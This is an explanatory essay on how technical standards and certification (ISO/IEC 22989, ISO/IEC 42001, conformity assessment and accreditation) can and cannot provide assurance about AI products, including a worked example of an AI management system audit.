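# Technical standards as assurance for AI products: what they can deliver and what limits them

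## What technical standards are and how they could assure AI products

A technical standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out requirements, definitions, methods or guidance for repeated use. There are standards for the dimensions of shipping containers, for how a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network and for how a company looks after its data. Most are voluntary, and firms follow them because customers ask or because a law or contract makes them binding. Since about 2016 standards bodies have also been writing standards for artificial intelligence. Much of the interest in that work comes from the hope that standards can provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a product or organisation has the properties its maker claims. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can rarely examine and test it, nor can a patient, and a regulator responsible for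 thousands of products can test only a few. If someone competent has checked the software against a published criterion, all of them can rely on that check.

The word is also used more loosely. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, counts software libraries such as PyTorch as standards of a sort, since they guide what programmers do. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that in debates about the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), it is often unclear what people mean by "standards". Only the narrow sense is much use for assurance, because a library, even one that everyone uses, contains no agreed text to check a product against.

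### Who writes standards

The best-known international standards come from two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. The two have run a joint committee for information technology since 1987, which by Cihon's count had published some 3,000 standards by 2019, including the JPEG image format. The committee set up its AI subcommittee, SC 42, in 2017. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association whose best-known standards are Ethernet and Wi-Fi, began its own series on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016.

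The European counterparts of the international standards bodies are CEN, which covers most subjects, and CENELEC, which covers electrical ones. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard in full under agreements with the international bodies. The European Commission prefers that they do this, but expects new European standards where the international ones do not match EU law. Experts who want to take part in JTC 21 apply through their national body.

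### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC develop standards under the same procedure, set out in the latest edition of their Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026). National bodies cast the votes. A national body that signs up for active work in a committee becomes a "participating member" of it.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting, and at least four or five members (depending on committee size) must supply experts |
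| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No fixed length | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 weeks, at most 16 | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on a final text | 6 weeks | Same as for enquiry |
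| Publication | ISO and IEC correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks | No vote |

At these lengths the ballots and the comment round take 38 weeks, and drafting and argument take up most of the rest. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. Drawing on four decades of such work, Farance (2019) writes in *Broad Guidance on Standardization, Development, Consensus-Building, Adoption, Use, Maintenance, and Referencing* that a standard typically takes three to five years to write and approve, and another 18 to 36 months for industry to adopt. Revision is slow too. Under the Directives a committee may leave a first edition unchanged for up to five years, and each later confirmation can add up to twelve more. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* says AI standards will probably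 need attention more often than the customary five-yearly review.

In standards work, consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on any substantial issue from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether opposition is sustained and whether consensus exists. It must try in good faith to resolve objections, but ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". ISO explains that working group members act as independent experts and do not speak for their countries. A published standard therefore reflects what enough of the people present could accept on technical grounds. This gives it authority, but how much depends a good deal on who was present, and in 2019 Cihon found the leading AI laboratories that worried most about risk "conspicuously absent".

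### Documents that nobody can be certified against

Some ISO and IEC documents contain no requirements to conform to. In the official definitions that Farance reproduces, a requirement conveys criteria to fulfil and uses "shall", while a recommendation conveys advice and uses "should". An auditor can check whether a requirement is met. A technical report contains neither requirements nor recommendations, because ISO and IEC allow it only to provide information, such as a survey of the state of the art. A technical specification may contain requirements, but committees use it when a subject is still developing, and two specifications with competing solutions can be in force at once. A publicly available specification is used for urgent needs. A simple majority can approve it, and it expires after six years unless a committee converts it into another type of document.

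Even a full International Standard may consist only of advice. ISO 20400, on sustainable procurement, is one example, and *ISO 20400 certification* (2023), a note for buyers, warns that offers of certification against it "have no value". Early work on AI standards included similar documents. When Cihon wrote, SC 42's working group on trustworthiness was drafting three technical reports, on the robustness of neural networks, on bias and on trustworthiness in general, none of which could have supported a certificate.

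### What a claim of conformity is about

When a standard contains requirements, the assurance it provides depends on what they apply to. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might claim to follow a vocabulary standard, meaning that its documents use words such as "bias" in the agreed sense. A buyer can then compare the firm's brochure with a rival's, but learns nothing about the software from this claim.

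Or the firm might conform to a management system standard, which covers how an organisation sets policy, manages risk and corrects itself. Examples are ISO 9001 on quality, ISO 14001 on the environment and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Conformity makes it more likely that somebody at the firm is responsible for noticing faults and has to act on them, but the firm could still sell a poor ranking tool. A process standard is closer to the product because it sets out steps for making it, as ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 does for the software life cycle. By conforming to a process standard, the firm claims that it planned, built and tested the tool in the prescribed way.

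Only a standard for product performance concerns what the tool does. It might require that, on a stated set of test applications, equally qualified men and women reach the shortlist at rates within a stated margin of each other. Many buyers probably imagine something like this when they see a certificate, but it is the hardest kind of standard to write, because the committee has to agree on the measure, the data and the threshold. Cihon, who groups standards for organisations and for processes together, observes that a process standard need not impose costs with each new version of a product. Process standards in this broad sense are therefore the cheapest to apply across many products, but buyers learn the least from them about any particular product.

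### From standard to certificate

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. Its official vocabulary is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). An assessment starts with a scheme, a set of rules that specifies what to assess, the requirements and the method. Assessors then gather evidence by testing a product in a laboratory, inspecting it or auditing an organisation. Somebody reviews the evidence, decides whether it is enough and, if it is, issues a statement of conformity.

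The weight of that statement depends on who issues it. A statement from the supplier is called a declaration, even if an outside consultant did the work under the supplier's control. A buyer can also carry out the assessment. A statement from a third party, a body independent of the supplier and with no interest as a user, is called certification. The threat of punishment can make a supplier's declaration credible. Cihon gives the example of the European CE mark, where national regulators punish violations when problems arise.

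ISO does not issue certificates, so no company is "certified by ISO". Separate certification bodies issue them. The company seeking certification chooses the body, and ISO advises it to evaluate several. Certification bodies get their business from the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Accreditation exists partly to counter that. An accreditation body examines the certification body and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026) lists the standards that apply to assessors: ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems, 17065 for those that certify products, 17025 for testing laboratories and 17011 for accreditation bodies.

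Accreditation also helps a certificate gain acceptance in other countries. Global ACI (2026), the world association of accreditation bodies, runs an arrangement under which its members recognise one another's accreditations. It took over this role from two older associations on 1 January 2026. UKAS, the British accreditor, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Accreditation is not compulsory. ISO notes that an unaccredited certifier may still be reputable, but anyone relying on its certificate has no independent confirmation of that.

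The person at the end of the chain usually has only the certificate to look at. Its scope matters first, because a statement about one product or office doesn't cover any other. Its date also matters, because certifiers repeat some of their checks to keep a statement valid, which ISO/IEC call surveillance. They can also suspend or withdraw the statement. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

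European law can give technical standards a legal effect. Since 1985 the EU has confined many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN, CENELEC or the telecommunications body ETSI write at the European Commission's request. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The EU's AI Act uses the same mechanism for high-risk systems.

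### The argument for scale

Cihon argues that AI standards spread good practice, give competing laboratories and states a shared basis for trust, and prevent duplicated effort. The institutions already exist, and their standards are widely used. In 2017 there were nearly 40,000 certifications to ISO/IEC 27001 in 159 countries and over 360,000 to ISO 14001 in 171 countries, although certifying a single facility to ISO 14001 could cost more than $100,000. World trade rules push governments towards international standards, public purchasers write them into tenders, and multinational companies demand them of contractors.

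These figures measure adoption rather than effect, and Cihon grants that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems. He also distinguishes two situations. With Wi-Fi, everyone gains from doing the same thing, so the standard needs little enforcement. With pollution, each firm does better by cheating while others comply, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so somebody must check compliance and reward or punish firms. Much of AI safety looks like the pollution case. Market pressure also weakens with distance from a sale. Four research and policy groups (FHI, FLI, CLTC and CFI) told NIST, the American standards agency, that customer demand understates the need for standards in safety research because nobody buys the research directly.

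For products that people do buy, one shared certificate can replace many duplicate assessments. If 200 buyers each vet the same 50 suppliers, they carry out 10,000 assessments. If every supplier instead obtains one certificate that all the buyers recognise, 50 are enough. Each new buyer then adds no assessments instead of 50, and each new supplier adds one instead of 200. The certifier's audit can be far more thorough than any single buyer's and still save money overall, as long as it costs less than 200 times as much. Even a $100,000 audit would cost each buyer only $500 per supplier. ISO's *Conformity assessment* similarly claims that shared standards for assessment reduce duplicate testing in international trade.

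This is scalable assurance. Its cost per product stays low as the number of products grows because people reuse the criteria, methods and results. It needs a common criterion, because if 50 of the 200 buyers want something the certificate does not cover and keep vetting every supplier, the total rises back to 2,550. It also needs a repeatable test, so that two competent assessors reach the same result on the same product. Farance warns that ratings such as low, medium and high require a standard method for assigning them. The product must be stable enough for last year's result to describe this year's version, which is difficult for software that its supplier can change overnight. Finally, the assessor must be honest, because one carelessly issued certificate misleads all 200 buyers, whereas if they vetted separately, some would probably catch what others missed.

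Some critics reject standards for AI because they think the technology is too immature for anyone to know yet what a standard should require. Others think good software practices, which developers adopt and enforce themselves, are already enough.

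## ISO/IEC 22989 and the question whether AI was ready for standards

When ISO and IEC founded SC 42 in 2017, the people who would use its standards did not agree on what AI was, and they still disagreed five years later. In the slides of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *ISO / IEC AI Workshop Series* (2022), a speaker on health informatics contrasts the US Food and Drug Administration, which describes AI broadly as the science and engineering of intelligent machines, with physicians who prefer the term "augmented intelligence". The speaker argues that people who can't agree on what to call a thing won't agree on what it should do. SC 42 had reasoned similarly from the start and made a vocabulary one of its first priorities. That vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, came out in 2022 and is a good case for testing the objection that AI was too immature to standardise.

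### What the committees started with

Ziegler (2020), in *A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed seven organisations that were active in the field in 2019. At the time, SC 42 had six groups drafting documents.

| Group | Subject | Documents in draft, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundations | 22989 on concepts and terminology; 23053, a framework for systems that use machine learning |
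| WG 2 | Big data | Three documents on architecture and analytics |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Technical reports on bias (24027), trustworthiness (24028) and the robustness of neural networks (24029-1); 23894 on risk management |
| WG 4 | Use cases | Technical report 24030 |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | Technical report 24372 |
| JWG 1, shared with the committee on IT governance | Governance | 38507 on what AI means for those who govern an organisation |

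Outside the big data group, five of the nine documents were technical reports, which contain no requirements. The others were the vocabulary, the framework, and two documents on risk and governance that ended up as guidance. A buyer could not have used anything on the list to check a product. An advisory group was also studying a management system standard, which later became ISO/IEC 42001.

According to *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the German committee on AI essentially reflects the programme of SC 42, and an Austrian working group prepares Austria's position in SC 42.

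IEEE chose harder subjects for its 14 projects, numbered P7000 to P7013. Each had its own working group, and many dealt with ethics. P7000 was a process for identifying users' ethical concerns early in a design. P7003 would let developers certify that they had followed current best practice against unjustified bias, for instance in choosing validation data. The P7009 group wanted to measure and certify how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. Another group planned to rate the settings in which nobody should use automated facial analysis, and another to score news outlets for accuracy. P7001 and P7002 dealt with transparency and privacy. A buyer would learn far more from a certificate for failing safely than from a shared vocabulary, but all 14 projects were still in development when Ziegler wrote.

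By the third quarter of 2019, the seven organisations had published only three AI-related standards between them. All three came from an older ISO/IEC group on big data that had since merged into SC 42. One was a vocabulary, and the other two were technical reports containing use cases and a roadmap. Ziegler also found that about half of all the activities were meant to produce a study or report rather than a standard.

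The trustworthiness group's first substantial document on AI itself was the technical report TR 24028. It surveys ways to build trust in AI systems, such as transparency and explainability, typical engineering pitfalls and threats, and approaches to assessing properties such as reliability, safety and privacy (ISO/IEC, 2020). Its scope statement excludes any specification of levels of trustworthiness, so a supplier cannot use the report to claim that its product is trustworthy enough for any purpose. This limit is easy to miss once a national body adopts the report. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is identical to the technical report but has "Indian Standard" on its cover.

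In 2020 DIN, Germany's standards body, published its *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*, which lists more than 70 needs for standards. Some 300 experts worked on it for about a year. Its most important finding for assurance is that AI systems lacked reliable quality criteria and test procedures. Further research would have to establish the metrics before anyone could certify AI components according to their risk. The second edition lists 116 needs, but it covers nine topics instead of seven, so the increase doesn't prove that the gap grew. Still, it hardly suggests that the committees were catching up.

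### What ISO/IEC 22989 defines

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) is a 60-page book of definitions and explanations for people who write other standards and for anyone who has to talk about AI across professions. In the introduction, ISO/IEC suggest that shared concepts allow people to compare the quality of products on the market on properties such as robustness and safety, though whether this is possible depends on the definitions.

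The central definition in ISO/IEC 22989 describes an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have defined. This is so broad that a spreadsheet that applies a fixed formula to an applicant's income and recommends a loan seems to fit. A note adds that the system can use various AI techniques to build a model, but it doesn't narrow the definition because it doesn't require the system to use them.

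The EU's AI Act has a narrower definition than ISO/IEC 22989. It covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The loan spreadsheet therefore falls outside the Act. The Act is wider in another respect, because a system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit", whereas under ISO/IEC 22989 humans define them. This matters for language models, which learn much of their behaviour from text without anyone specifying it. A firm that used the ISO/IEC definition to list the systems that must comply with the Act could easily get the list wrong.

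The word "autonomy" causes more trouble because ISO/IEC 22989 and the AI Act use it differently. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is autonomous if it can change its own intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. Hardly any product on sale appears to do that. The AI Act describes AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy", meaning some independence from human involvement. The nearest ISO/IEC term for that is "automation".

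ISO and IEC also define autonomy inconsistently across their own documents. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a web page that compares such definitions, lists three. One is in 22989. Another, in a 2020 technical report on software testing, calls a system autonomous if it can work for sustained periods without human intervention. The third, in TR 24028, from the same committee as 22989, refers to a system governed by its own rules as a result of learning. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs unattended for a week is autonomous under the testing report but not under 22989. A purchaser who writes "autonomous" into a contract would therefore have to name the document whose definition applies.

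### Definitions that can be tested and definitions that name a goal

A definition is useful to an assessor if it clearly includes some products and excludes others. The definitions in ISO/IEC 22989 vary a lot in how well they do this.

| Term | Definition, in short | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Data for assessing a final model, separate from the training and validation data | Whether the datasets overlap, given access to them |
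| Continuous learning | Incremental training while the system is in operation | Whether the model changes in use, from the supplier's records |
| Automated | Works without human intervention under specified conditions | Whether it does, once someone has specified the conditions |
| General AI | Handles a broad range of tasks with satisfactory performance | Nothing, until someone fixes the tasks and the pass mark |
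| Robustness | Maintains its level of performance under any circumstances | Performance in whichever circumstances the assessor tries |
| Trustworthiness | Able to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Nothing, until someone lists the expectations |

The definitions near the top of the table concern facts about how a system was built or is operated, while those at the bottom name goals and concern what a buyer most wants to know.

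Taken literally, the definition of robustness would prevent any supplier from showing that a product is robust, because no test covers all circumstances. A committee that wanted a requirement would have to replace "any circumstances" with a list. For software that reads chest X-rays, it might demand that accuracy fall by no more than two percentage points on images from any of ten named scanners. A vocabulary can reasonably leave this to later documents, but those documents have mostly left it open too. In TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC (2021) catalogues methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Some are mathematical, such as proving a "maximum stable space", which is roughly how far an input can change before the network's answer might change with it. Others are empirical, including field trials and benchmarks. The catalogue gives engineers methods to try, but it does not specify how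 much robustness is enough. Four years later, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Vagueness* that under the AI Act both the definition of robustness and the methods for assessing it remained underspecified, so providers had little concrete direction on how to demonstrate compliance.

The definition of trustworthiness goes back to an advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee for information technology, which distilled the common elements of contributions from many committees. The definition is broad enough for all of them, but it leaves open whose expectations count, and these can conflict. A hospital may want software that misses as few tumours as possible, while its radiologists want fewer false alarms. The phrase "in a verifiable way" is still useful, because a supplier who offers only assurances has not shown trustworthiness in the defined sense.

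ISO/IEC 22989 came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Its table of contents has headings for expert systems, genetic algorithms and the internet of things, but none for generative AI. SC 42 has since been working on an amendment to cover it. The first edition was still current in May 2026, and the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026) adopted the 2022 vocabulary that year through a European version from 2023.

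### The argument that AI was not ready

Thomas Zielke wrote *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Standardization?* (2020) while SC 42 was still drafting its first documents. He reviewed the state of ISO's AI project, analysed American patent data and worked through examples of what an AI standard might contain. He found that many open research questions made AI standardisation appear premature from a scientific point of view, but concluded that there was "a sound basis for starting".

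Judging by the research he cites, the open questions were serious. One 2019 paper, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, introduced a benchmark for how well image classifiers handle common image corruptions. Another paper from that year tried to reconcile the practice of machine learning with the textbook theory of when a model will generalise to new data. A survey covered "concept drift", in which a system's accuracy decays because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from. A committee writing performance requirements in 2020 would have had to rely on year-old tests and a theory that researchers were still revising.

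The argument against early standards is that a performance requirement needs a measure that tracks the property people care about, and researchers find out which measures do this by using them for years and seeing where they fail. If a system can score well on a measure and still fail in use, a certificate based on that measure misleads everyone who relies on it. Until researchers know which measures are reliable, a committee can either choose one that may turn out to be wrong or write requirements too general for anyone to check.

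That argument is about missing methods. People who call AI standards premature may instead mean that early standards lock in bad methods, or that standards take so long to publish that practice has already moved on. Each claim has different evidence and different replies.

### Missing methods

Settled methods were almost certainly missing in 2020, since DIN's experts, who favoured standards, also reported this. In some areas, more testing may not produce them. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* points out that people still debate what algorithmic fairness requires, and draws a comparison with ISO 26000 on social responsibility, which ISO developed before the concept had matured and which ended up as guidance rather than a certifiable standard. An immature subject may therefore lead to a harmless standard more often than a bad one. But harmless guidance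 would not be enough for the AI Act, which relies on standards to give a presumption of conformity.

The usual reply is that only performance thresholds need mature methods. A committee can agree on what "test data" means, or require a company to have a process, without knowing how to measure fairness. ISO/IEC 5259-3, one of SC 42's data quality standards, sets requirements of this second kind. According to the scope in the 2022 workshop slides, it contains requirements for managing the quality of data used in machine learning, but no detailed process, methods or metrics, since organisations can tailor a reference process to their own needs. An auditor could use it to check whether a company manages its data quality, but not whether the data is good. The companion part on measures was then a working draft with 18 characteristics, including accuracy, completeness, balance and similarity.

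This reply is a good defence of starting early, since SC 42 could define a life cycle or a training set before it knew how to test robustness. It is a much weaker defence of standards as assurance, because the documents a committee can write early tell a buyer the least about a product. SC 42's output has grown a great deal since Ziegler's survey. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* counted 31 published standards and 35 in development in 2024. Guidance is still an important part of that output, however. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts the certifiable ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance documents such as ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, published in May 2025. A draft on human oversight that went to ballot that November is also guidance.

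A lack of expertise may be part of the reason. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that SC 42's members mostly lack deep technical knowledge of AI because they are general standards organisations. That is true of the national bodies that vote, but not necessarily of the people they send. SC 42's data group alone had more than 310 experts from 27 countries in 2022.

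### Lock-in

Committees can revise a standard to correct a bad choice, but revision is slow and other documents come to depend on the first version. Standards bodies in at least eleven countries, among them Japan, India, Australia and Brazil, have adopted the 22989 vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022). ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a specification that was about to be published in August 2025, maps its testing processes onto the life cycle stages in 22989. If SC 42 changed those stages, the testing specification would need revision too, and each country that had adopted the vocabulary would have to adopt the new text. SC 42 has until July 2027 to review the first edition of 22989, and it may leave the text unchanged.

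Standards do get reviewed: ISO lists ISO/IEC TS 5723, a separate nine-page trustworthiness vocabulary also from July 2022, as having reached the close of a review. So far, though, the AI standards have had little to lock in except terminology. People drafting a contract can work around an awkward definition of autonomy if they are careful. A flawed robustness test would do more damage, because developers would tune their products to pass it and laboratories would invest in running it. The danger of lock-in therefore grows as SC 42 moves from vocabulary to measurement, although that move also makes its standards more useful for assurance.

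### Drafting time and the pace of releases

The best-known case of a committee standard losing to one developed through use comes from computer networks. In 1977 ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for connecting computers of any make, and in 1984 it published the reference model. ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, had already switched at the start of 1983 to TCP/IP, a simpler set of protocols that engineers improved by running them. Governments backed OSI, and from 1990 American federal agencies had to specify it when they bought new networks, but TCP/IP became established anyway, and by 1995 the US government had dropped the requirement.

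OSI shows that official backing cannot save a standard that arrives after people have found something that works. It also supports SC 42's decision to begin with terminology, because OSI's vocabulary has lasted best. Network engineers still describe their systems in terms of its seven layers. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because failure is harder to notice in a safety test than in a network protocol. Users notice an inferior protocol when their computers don't connect, but a product may go on passing a safety test that no longer matches it, with a certificate that looks the same as before.

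SC 42's own schedules suggest that the lag is real. The committee approved the project for ISO/IEC 5259-1, which covers only an overview, terminology and examples for data quality, in July 2020. In 2022 it planned to publish the standard in May 2024, nearly four years after approval. The committee can go faster when a draft is ready at the start. For ISO/IEC 8183, on the data life cycle, the committee draft had the same date as the project's approval, and the plan allowed 15 months from then to publication. AI developers move much faster. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 a few weeks before SC 42 approved the 5259-1 project, and by the planned publication month it had also released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

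*Solutions for frontier AI safety* concludes that conventional standards processes, even accelerated ones, are unlikely on their own to deliver timely and robust solutions for the most advanced AI. This seems right for tests of what a particular model can do, since a list of dangerous tasks drawn up in 2022 would be little help in assessing a model released in 2026.

But counting releases overstates the problem for other kinds of standard, since a new model does not make every requirement obsolete. Test data had to be separate from training data for the image classifiers of 2019, and it still must be for language models, although this is much harder to check when the training data includes a large part of the public web. A standard becomes outdated when the kind of system changes, as happened when generative AI arrived just after ISO/IEC 22989 appeared. Such changes come every few years,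 so a standards committee could keep up with them if it revised promptly, but four years after publication SC 42 had not yet revised its basic vocabulary.

### What happens if committees wait

If standards bodies wait for the science to settle, companies will write their own rules in the meantime, and those may be hard to displace later, as TCP/IP was. This is a serious argument for starting early, but it overstates the difference between formal standards and private rules. Lorenz (2021), in *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, describes technical standardisation as the private sector's counterpart to regulation and notes that companies are strongly involved even in standards on ethics. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* adds that the leading firms that influence standards are competing over AI capabilities, and so have reason to resist safety standards that might constrain performance.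 A formal process does offer published voting rules, national bodies that can object, and a text that a rival or a regulator can hold a company to, but these advantages do not make it independent of industry.

Waiting also leaves products that now contain AI under older standards, many of which fit them poorly. *AI at work* (2021), a survey of standards for AI in factories and personnel departments, includes several that are relevant but had no AI-specific requirements. *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, which discusses a British government plan for AI assurance, describes many standards for checking software as inadequate for AI, because a system that learns can develop errors that nobody coded.

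DIN expected a large part of its collection of about 30,000 standards to have points of contact with AI. To find out how large the problem was, it ran a project from January 2022 to June 2024 in which experts examined roughly 1,100 of them in detail. Seeliger reports in *AI Readiness of Standards* that the team had no precedent for an AI-ready standard, so it wrote its own definition. A standard counts as ready if it is specific enough to cover the use of AI, is unambiguous for its users, and ensures that a compliant AI system is and remains secure for its intended purpose. The team then revised its evaluation method 20 times.

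Computer vision was the main reason old standards needed attention. Many standards refer to visual inspection, and Seeliger recommends creating a common standard for it and replacing wording that relies on human judgement with explicit, objective descriptions. A trained inspector can follow an instruction to look for visible damage, but the instruction doesn't specify an error rate for a camera system to meet.

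The experts often disagreed about the same document, partly because they had different ideas of what AI was and where it was practical. Reviews meant to remove these differences left some in place. To cover the remaining standards, the project built a prototype AI tool that sorts documents by readiness. The experts who prepared its training data could not label graphs, schematics or tables, where many engineering standards state their requirements.

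## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of AI governance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is SC 42's management system standard. An auditor can check its requirements without an agreed measure of fairness. *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, a page from the American audit firm Linford & Co, describes it as the first certifiable international standard for AI governance. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), the standard applies to organisations of any size or sector that provide or use products or services involving AI. A laboratory that trains language models and a travel agency that uses one to answer emails could therefore hold the same certificate.

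In both cases, the certificate covers the organisation. Manimbo (2026) explains in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches". Manimbo runs the ISO and AI services at Schellman, an American certification body whose clients include several large AI companies.

### What a company has to do

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, roughly in the order in which a company would build the management system. Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) is a guide to them. The firm that sells software for ranking job applicants can again serve as an example.

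The firm starts by setting the scope of its management system. It lists who has an interest in its AI, such as applicants, employers and regulators, works out whether it is a producer, provider or customer of AI in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989, and decides which of its activities the system will cover. It has a lot of freedom in this decision. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that the scope can be a single department. Schellman finds that clients generally choose the systems their customers use, because customers are usually the ones asking for a certificate. The firm could include its ranking tool and leave out the AI it uses to screen its own job applicants. But it could not leave out problematic parts of the ranking tool, because the certifier has to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks of the AI system concerned.

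Next, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The policy might commit the firm to testing every new version of the tool for age bias and make the head of product answerable for this.

Then the firm assesses its risks. It sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each problem is, and decides what to do about it. Managers must approve whatever risk remains. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on this step by adapting ISO's general advice on risk management to AI.

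The firm also carries out an impact assessment of what the tool could do to individuals, groups and society. It must record what happens to a qualified applicant whom the tool ranks last, even if the firm would never hear about it. The results go into the risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 offers guidance on conducting and documenting an impact assessment, but an auditor cannot fail the firm merely for ignoring that guidance or ISO/IEC 23894.

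The firm now has to choose its controls, meaning the measures that keep risks down. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them in nine areas:

- policies for AI
- internal organisation
- resources
- impact assessment
- the AI system life cycle
- data
- information for interested parties
- use of AI systems
- relations with suppliers and customers

The firm compares its measures with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it has included and excluded. *Third Party Attestation*, a presentation by the accounting firm BDO, includes the statement among the main steps towards certification. The statement is probably the most informative document in the system for a buyer, because two certified companies may have adopted different controls.

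Many of the controls require a decision but leave its content to the company. One life cycle control, for example, requires the company to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and to specify criteria for doing so. The hiring firm could satisfy this control with a demanding bias test or a fairly weak one, as long as it can justify the choice against its own risk assessment.

The remaining requirements keep the management system running. The firm trains its staff, keeps records, repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and audits itself. Top management reviews the results. When the firm finds that it has broken one of its own rules or a requirement of the standard, it must correct the problem, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

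### One audit from start to finish

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist of the rules for an audit of this kind. NABCB accredits certification bodies in India and uses it to examine them. The checklist combines ISO/IEC 17021-1, which governs the certification of all management systems, with ISO/IEC 42006, which added rules for AI in 2025.

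If the hiring firm applies for a certificate, it states the scope it wants and discloses whether a consultant helped it prepare. The certifier may not advise the firm on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out the firm's internal audits, and ISO/IEC 42006 specifically forbids avoiding this rule by calling the audits inspections or assessments.

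The firm must also report in advance what it will not show the auditors, which can include source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without this material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the firm grants suitable access. If it can, the firm may be certified without any auditor having seen the code.

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) bases audit time on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for other factors. This makes sense for a management system, which is mostly about people. But it means that a small company starts with a low audit time even if its product reaches millions of users.

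Stage 1 is mainly reading and takes one or two days, according to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an account by a manager at Schellman who works on ISO certifications. The auditor checks whether the firm has designed a complete system and is ready for the full audit. *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024), by the certifier SIS Certifications, lists what it expects to see. The list begins with the manual, the organisation's role, the interested parties and their needs, the scope, a description of how the processes interact, and a statement of commitment from top management. The auditor also reads the risk assessment and the AI policy, then writes a report, which the certifier reviews before allowing stage 2 to begin.

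Stage 2 takes one to three weeks. The auditor checks whether the system works in practice and whether the firm "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The rules list three methods: interviews, observation of processes, and review of documents and records. They don't specify whom to interview, but the opening meeting is with management and, where appropriate, the people responsible for the activities under audit. At the hiring firm, the auditor would probably talk to the head of product, the engineers who retrain the ranking model and whoever handles complaints. If the policy requires a bias test before every release, the auditor might ask an engineer to explain the test, then check the records of several releases to see whether someone ran it and who signed it off.

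The auditor checks only a sample, so the audit can miss lapses. Suppose a firm made 50 releases in a year and skipped the bias test for five of them. An auditor who picks five releases at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the gaps. If the firm skipped the test for half its releases, the chance rises to more than 97%. An audit is therefore good at exposing a company that ignores its own rules but much less good at finding occasional lapses, even though a single untested release of an AI product can cause harm. The auditor must tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling leaves some uncertainty, and the written report must include a disclaimer saying so.

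If the auditor finds a major failure to meet a requirement, the firm must correct it and the certifier must verify the correction before issuing a certificate. For a minor failure, a credible plan to correct it is enough. The auditor may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because that would be consulting. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

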